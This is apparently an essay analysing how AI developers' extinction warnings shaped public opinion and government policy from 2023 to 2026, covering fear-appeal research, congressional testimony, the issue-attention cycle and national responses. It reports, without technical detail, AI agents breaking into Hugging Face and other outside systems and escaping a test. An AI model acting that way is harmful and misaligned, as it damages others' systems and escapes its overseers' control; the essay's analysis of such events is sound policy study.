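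The design closest to a proper test comes from China. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, showed 635 adults a mock social media post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. Zhang randomly varied the post's source (an AI company, scientists, the government, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI system) and whether the risk was visible or invisible. Participants then rated the post's credibility and their fear of AI. Zhang's public description of the data gives no results. With only about 106 people for each source, the experiment would probably detect only fairly large differences, and it does not separate former employees from companies.

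Experts may also affect which dangers people think about. Neri and Cozman argued in 2019 that experts' public statements can amplify concern about particular threats, such as existential risk, and that this concern owes more to expert discussion than to actual incidents, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025). The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened the claim about incidents. Brauner and colleagues compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts and found that the experts saw lower risks and greater benefits. If the public adopted the average expert's view, it would worry less. Experts who warn of extinction are more vocal than their colleagues and may be right, but they were not typical of the experts surveyed.

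### Fear and something to do about it

Decades of research on health campaigns suggest that frightening people usually works modestly well. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, which would put a typical person who got the frightening message ahead of about 61% of those who did not. Messages worked better if they also told people what they could do that would be effective. An earlier meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) found that strong fear without a convincing remedy produced the most defensive reactions, such as denial.

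No individual can make superintelligence safe in the way that a smoker can give up cigarettes, and many developer warnings give the public little to do. Evan Hubinger asked for nothing in his reply to Coxon, and Coxon's request was to other researchers. The research on health would suggest adding a specific step, such as asking a legislator to support a particular bill, though people may doubt that writing to a legislator works as well as getting vaccinated.

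*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is more pessimistic about appealing to fear of extinction. Its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want to mobilise the public on AI risk. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, and that people struggle to relate extinction to their own lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children were also very effective, and those about existential risk did worst.

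The method ranks messages well but cannot show that the lowest-ranked ones fail. A warning about extinction could motivate people to act and still come last behind five stronger themes. The rankings also rely on participants' judgements of what would motivate them, and people often predict their own behaviour badly. The test also did not show that fear of death caused the low ranking, since the messages might have seemed implausible. Engagious' results fit that simpler explanation, because a real incident made the danger more believable but no less deadly.

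### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people respond differently to the same extinction warning when it comes from an AI company executive, a former employee or an independent scientist. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal for a new communications body, found no organisation that studies both what to say about AI safety and who should say it, and then trains trusted people to say it.

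The 2023 extinction statement would make such an experiment fairly easy, because Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio all signed the same sentence. Researchers could truthfully attribute it to an executive in one version and to a scientist in another. They could also describe Hinton as a former Google employee to some participants and as a Turing Award winner to others, which would change the role without changing the person. Another group would read the sentence with no name, and a further group would read something unrelated. Using several executives and scientists would reduce the chance that one person's popularity decided the result.

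The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three studies. The researchers could also randomly choose some participants to learn about something they can do. Participants could then estimate the probability of extinction, divide a fixed budget between existential risk and present harms, and decide whether to send a real message to a legislator. Asking them again a month later would show whether any effects lasted. Ideally the funding would come from neither an AI company nor a group that campaigns on AI safety.

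Before participants read anything, researchers should ask them whether they think AI companies gain or lose by warning about their own technology. An executive's name might make the warning more convincing to people who think it hurts the company and less convincing to people who think it is an advertisement. These effects could cancel out, and averaging across all participants would then make it look as if the speaker made no difference.

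## What governments did after the warnings

Three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, leaders of the biggest American AI companies signed a legally unenforceable safety accord at the White House. Bipartisan Senate talks on a safety law had already stalled. The US government's most forceful action towards an AI developer in 2026 came in June, before Coxon's warning and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

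Governments can respond to a warning with notice, commitment or constraint. Notice means speeches, hearings and summits, which require little of a government. Commitment means money or a lasting institution. Constraint means binding rules that stop a company from doing something it would otherwise do. A warning can get a lot of notice without leading to any new limits on companies.

It is harder to tell whether a warning caused any of these measures, because officials also react to incidents, elections, lobbyists and rival countries. Timing rules out some explanations, since a bill drafted in June cannot be a response to a resignation in September. The content of a measure also helps, because a rule about hacking is more likely to be a response to a break-in than to a forecast of extinction.

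### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the American public rarely concentrates on any domestic problem for long, even a crucial one that remains unsolved. He described a cycle of five stages:

1. *Pre-problem.* The problem exists and worries some experts, but the public has hardly noticed it.
2. *Alarmed discovery.* Dramatic events frighten people, and politicians promise a quick solution.
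3. *Realising the cost.* People learn that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from those who benefit from the way things are.
4. *Decline.* People become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about it, and a newer problem takes its place.
5. *Post-problem.* Interest returns only now and then, but the institutions founded during the alarm usually survive.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting in itself. Extinction from AI meets the first two conditions, since nobody has suffered from it yet and millions of people use chatbots or own shares in the companies that make them. It does not meet the third because it is exciting, and each new incident can renew that excitement, so attention may return to it more often than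 to a problem such as bad public transport.

Downs relied on his own impressions, but Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, using 2,071 cases in which the US government created, replaced or closed a federal body between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In areas such as defence, welfare and transport, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, and the government replaced organisations more often than it abolished them outright. Peters and Hogwood warned that a reorganisation can leave policy unchanged, so an agency's survival is weak evidence that it achieves anything.

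If AI safety follows this pattern, governments should have lost enthusiasm when the costs became clear, but the bodies they founded in 2023 should have survived in some form.

### Who testifies to Congress

Witnesses at congressional hearings are a convenient measure of notice. Stanford HAI counted five at hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The mix of witnesses also changed:

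| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other, including nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 2019–20 | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| 2021–22 | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 2023–24 | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 2025 | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

In 2023 and 2024, when Congress first rushed to hear about AI, academics' share grew and industry's did not. Industry's share jumped to 37% in 2025, after the government had turned from safety towards competition with China, so it is hard to blame the warnings of 2023 for the increase.

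Witnesses help frame the problem for legislators, so the mix of witnesses affects who defines the danger. About 38 people from industry testified in 2025, compared with about 15 academics. Companies know the most about unreleased models, so a committee that did not invite them would be badly informed. But legislators also need people who can tell them when a company is exaggerating a danger or leaving one out. Academics and government officials are well placed to do that, but their combined share of witnesses fell from 61% in 2017–18 to 25% in 2025.

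The figures do not show what witnesses said. An industry witness may come from a chipmaker or a small start-up and never mention extinction. Stanford HAI's 12 subject areas do not include loss of control. Between 2017 and 2025, general AI governance drew 113 witnesses, and national security and defence drew 74. Senators heard about immediate risks as well as distant ones. The "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, the subject of *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), included one on election deepfakes and one on the views of industry insiders.

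### 2023: the first test

Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that if AI went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, but Congress never created one.

The warnings had more success in Britain. The government announced its AI taskforce in April, after the pause letter but before Geoffrey Hinton left Google and before the extinction statement. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in late May, and about two weeks later he announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, the United States, China and 26 other countries, along with the European Union, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute.

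This is good evidence that developers' warnings can lead to commitment, because within months the summit and the institutes were dealing with the dangers the developers had described. ChatGPT would probably have forced governments to do something about AI anyway, and Sunak had his own reasons to want Britain at the centre of the response. But without the warnings, he might well have held a summit about jobs or investment instead.

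President Biden signed an executive order on AI just before the summit. It required developers to report on advanced models, and it also covered privacy, civil rights and the workforce. The reporting requirement did constrain developers, but only lightly, and a later president could revoke it without Congress.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite Ursula von der Leyen's use of the extinction statement in the European Parliament in September 2023 as a sign that talk of catastrophe was already influencing policy. But her speech cannot explain the EU's AI Act, because the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 and the Parliament had backed rules for general-purpose models three months before she spoke.

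Their other European example is more persuasive. In 2024 the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, who had warned of extinction from AI, to chair one of the groups that wrote the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code covers loss of control, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act's binding duties, which began to apply in August 2025. Helping to write it gave Bengio a more direct way to constrain companies than making speeches.

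### 2025: the reversal

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, and within days he signed another that aimed to secure American dominance in AI. In February the United States and Britain refused to endorse the Paris AI summit's declaration, which 60 countries signed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain said it refused partly because the text did not deal seriously enough with national security.

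This looks like Downs's third stage, with losing to China as the consequence politicians had come to fear. DeepSeek's release of a strong Chinese model in January heightened that fear. But the election explains the American reversal better than any loss of public interest, because the Republicans had campaigned on repealing Biden's order. Congress also remained interested in AI, hearing from 102 witnesses in 2025, only 22% fewer than at the peak.

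The reversal also suggests that developers' warnings have limited influence by themselves, since the people in power had changed much more than the warnings had. Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark all gave frightening warnings in 2025, but the federal government still moved towards lighter rules.

The safety institutes survived, as Downs would have expected, but Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of theirs. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

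State governments took a different course from Washington and passed more laws on AI. Stanford HAI counted 150 in 2025, compared with fewer than ten in 2020, though most did not concern extinction. In July 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a spending bill. In December Trump issued an executive order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds from states.

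California's SB 53 is the best American example of a binding rule that followed a warning. In June 2025 a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom warned of "irreversible harms" and proposed safety measures, transparency measures, and whistleblower protections. Three months later he signed SB 53, which included all three. The warning did not come from a company, though, and the legislature weakened the bill before passing it.

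### June 2026: pressure before release

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

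Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. That is a strong constraint, but an odd one, because it depends on officials' discretion. *The Information* reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information on the framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell what a company had to do to satisfy it.

Security concerns explain this better than warnings about AI's risks do. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands, and they would be a strange choice for a government worried mainly that a model might escape from its own developer. Earlier warnings, such as Amodei's long January essay on AI's risks, might have contributed, but the July break-in and the September warnings cannot have caused any of this.

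### Congress after September

Congress noticed the September warnings almost immediately. On 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

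Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described the main bipartisan bills. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, gave details of what Senate negotiators were discussing.

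| Proposal | What it would do | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan (House) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk; override state laws on AI development for three years | Not enough support |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Impose a "duty of care"; let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions; let the government block unsafe models; override state laws | Talks at a standstill |
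| Hawley–Blumenthal (Senate) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control | Sponsors pressing for a vote |
| Lieu–Moran (House) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Sponsor seeking support |

Most of these ideas predated the warnings. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the Obernolte–Trahan draft on 4 June. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their bill in 2025. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were building on a bill from the previous Congress. The warnings gave sponsors a reason to demand action on work they had already done. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional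 leaders for a vote.

The momentum faded before the end of September. On 16 September Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the window for action before November's midterm elections "essentially shut". Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their policy lunch that week had not covered AI regulation in depth. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by 29 September Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, were describing their talks as stalled. Cruz said his committee could now take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress.

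Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried to get a different AI safety bill through the Senate, but a Republican objection blocked it. According to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), two of his other bills passed the Senate, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency.

Congress ran out of time because of the election calendar, but the parties also disagreed about substance. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. A single national standard appeals to companies that would otherwise have to follow many state laws, and some AI safety advocates disliked the Obernolte–Trahan bill for the same reason. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China.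 People who fully accepted Coxon's warning could still disagree about whether federal law should override state laws.

### The White House accord

Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". On 14 September he posted that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Anthropic's experience in June gave some support to the claim about government power. Johnson thought the companies could police themselves, but he announced on 15 September that he and Trump were "summoning" their leaders to a meeting.

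The meeting on 29 September produced a written accord, which Trump signed with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a committee of each company's board review the results, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord also covers protections against AI systems gaining access they should not have, and a ten-person board is planned to oversee the effort, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

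Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, though its text leaves room to turn its steps into law later. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. Amodei and Altman had agreed more than two weeks earlier to admit outside evaluators. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology.

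The accord therefore constrained nobody, and only the planned board came close to a government commitment. Still, it is hard to see why Trump would have asked executives to sign a safety document two weeks after calling the danger a hoax if there had been no warnings. The midterms probably mattered too. Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and the executives also agreed to do more for communities near data centres, which had drawn opposition in both parties.

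### The states and Europe after September

California took the most forceful action of any state that autumn. On 16 November it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made such an attack foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, the case could constrain every developer without a new law, because companies would know they might have to pay for what their agents do. The July break-in is clearly the main cause of the lawsuit, which California could have brought even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

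The EU already had binding duties for general-purpose models, so it had less need to respond. Its main legislative change of the year came before September and mostly loosened the rules. The amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

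At EU leaders' first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November, von der Leyen promoted seven large computing centres that would cost about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. Three years earlier she had quoted the extinction statement. Europe's fear of falling behind seems to explain her change of emphasis better than the evidence about AI's dangers, which had become more worrying since 2023.

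### China and the *Qiushi* essay

Chinese readers heard about the warnings within two days. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* published a report online on 10 September, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. China dismissed the alarm as "fearmongering", according to Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). She thought Beijing was more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart. That week, Noah Smith argued in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that China needed to be "properly scared".

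Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The commitment was modest, and Trump said soon afterwards that he had not wanted to do much with China because America was ahead. The news site ifeng reported that on 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards.

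On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could give AI goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. It also said that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said its language on existential risk was the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

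The essay draws attention to AI risks but does not call for slowing AI development, and jacquesthibs cautions that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. It is unclear what prompted the essay. American developers' warnings had been in the Chinese press for two months, but its reference to models escaping constraints fits the summer's incidents at least as well as those warnings. Chinese laboratories had also begun to talk openly about self-improving AI. The date suggests a diplomatic motive too, because Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days later.

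After that meeting, Trump said the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's brief account added few details. Diplomats have been concerned about human control of weapons for years, so a resignation at Anthropic probably had little influence on that agreement.

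### The break-in or the warnings?

The attack on Hugging Face in July is the most serious rival explanation for the attention AI got that autumn. It was a real case of AI agents doing serious damage that their developer had not intended, which earlier warnings had lacked. Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its own models had broken into outside systems. The last disclosure came a day after Coxon's post.

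The timing suggests that the warnings, and not the break-in alone, drew attention to AI safety. If the break-in had been enough, attention should have peaked in July or August, but most people in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of it. Coxon's post reached a huge audience within days, and television news and the White House summons followed within a week or so. The evidence is less clear for Congress, because its members usually spend August away from Washington, and September was their first good opportunity to act on something that happened in July.

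Jan Leike's resignation in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 were also warnings, but no similar break-in supported them, and neither prompted a rush in Congress like September's. Coxon had other advantages, including public support from Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks. But the break-in probably made his warning easier to believe, and his warning then drew attention to the break-in, which many people had missed.

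The officials' proposals look more like a response to the incidents. Audits, shutdown powers and protection against unintended access are sensible reactions to agents that escape a test and attack another company. Very few American politicians proposed measures that someone who accepted Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% might want, such as a halt to building more capable systems. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to the hacking incidents when he questioned the accord's reliance on self-policing.

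Researchers could test this by recording whether members of Congress who spoke about AI from July to October cited the break-in, the Anthropic researchers or both. If references to the break-in were already rising before 8 September, the warnings deserve less of the credit.

The midterm elections will make it harder to tell whether later government action was a response to the warnings. Athena Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) suggests that the Democrats' gains could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. If Congress passes a safety law in 2027, the change in its membership may be a bigger reason than anything AI developers said in September.
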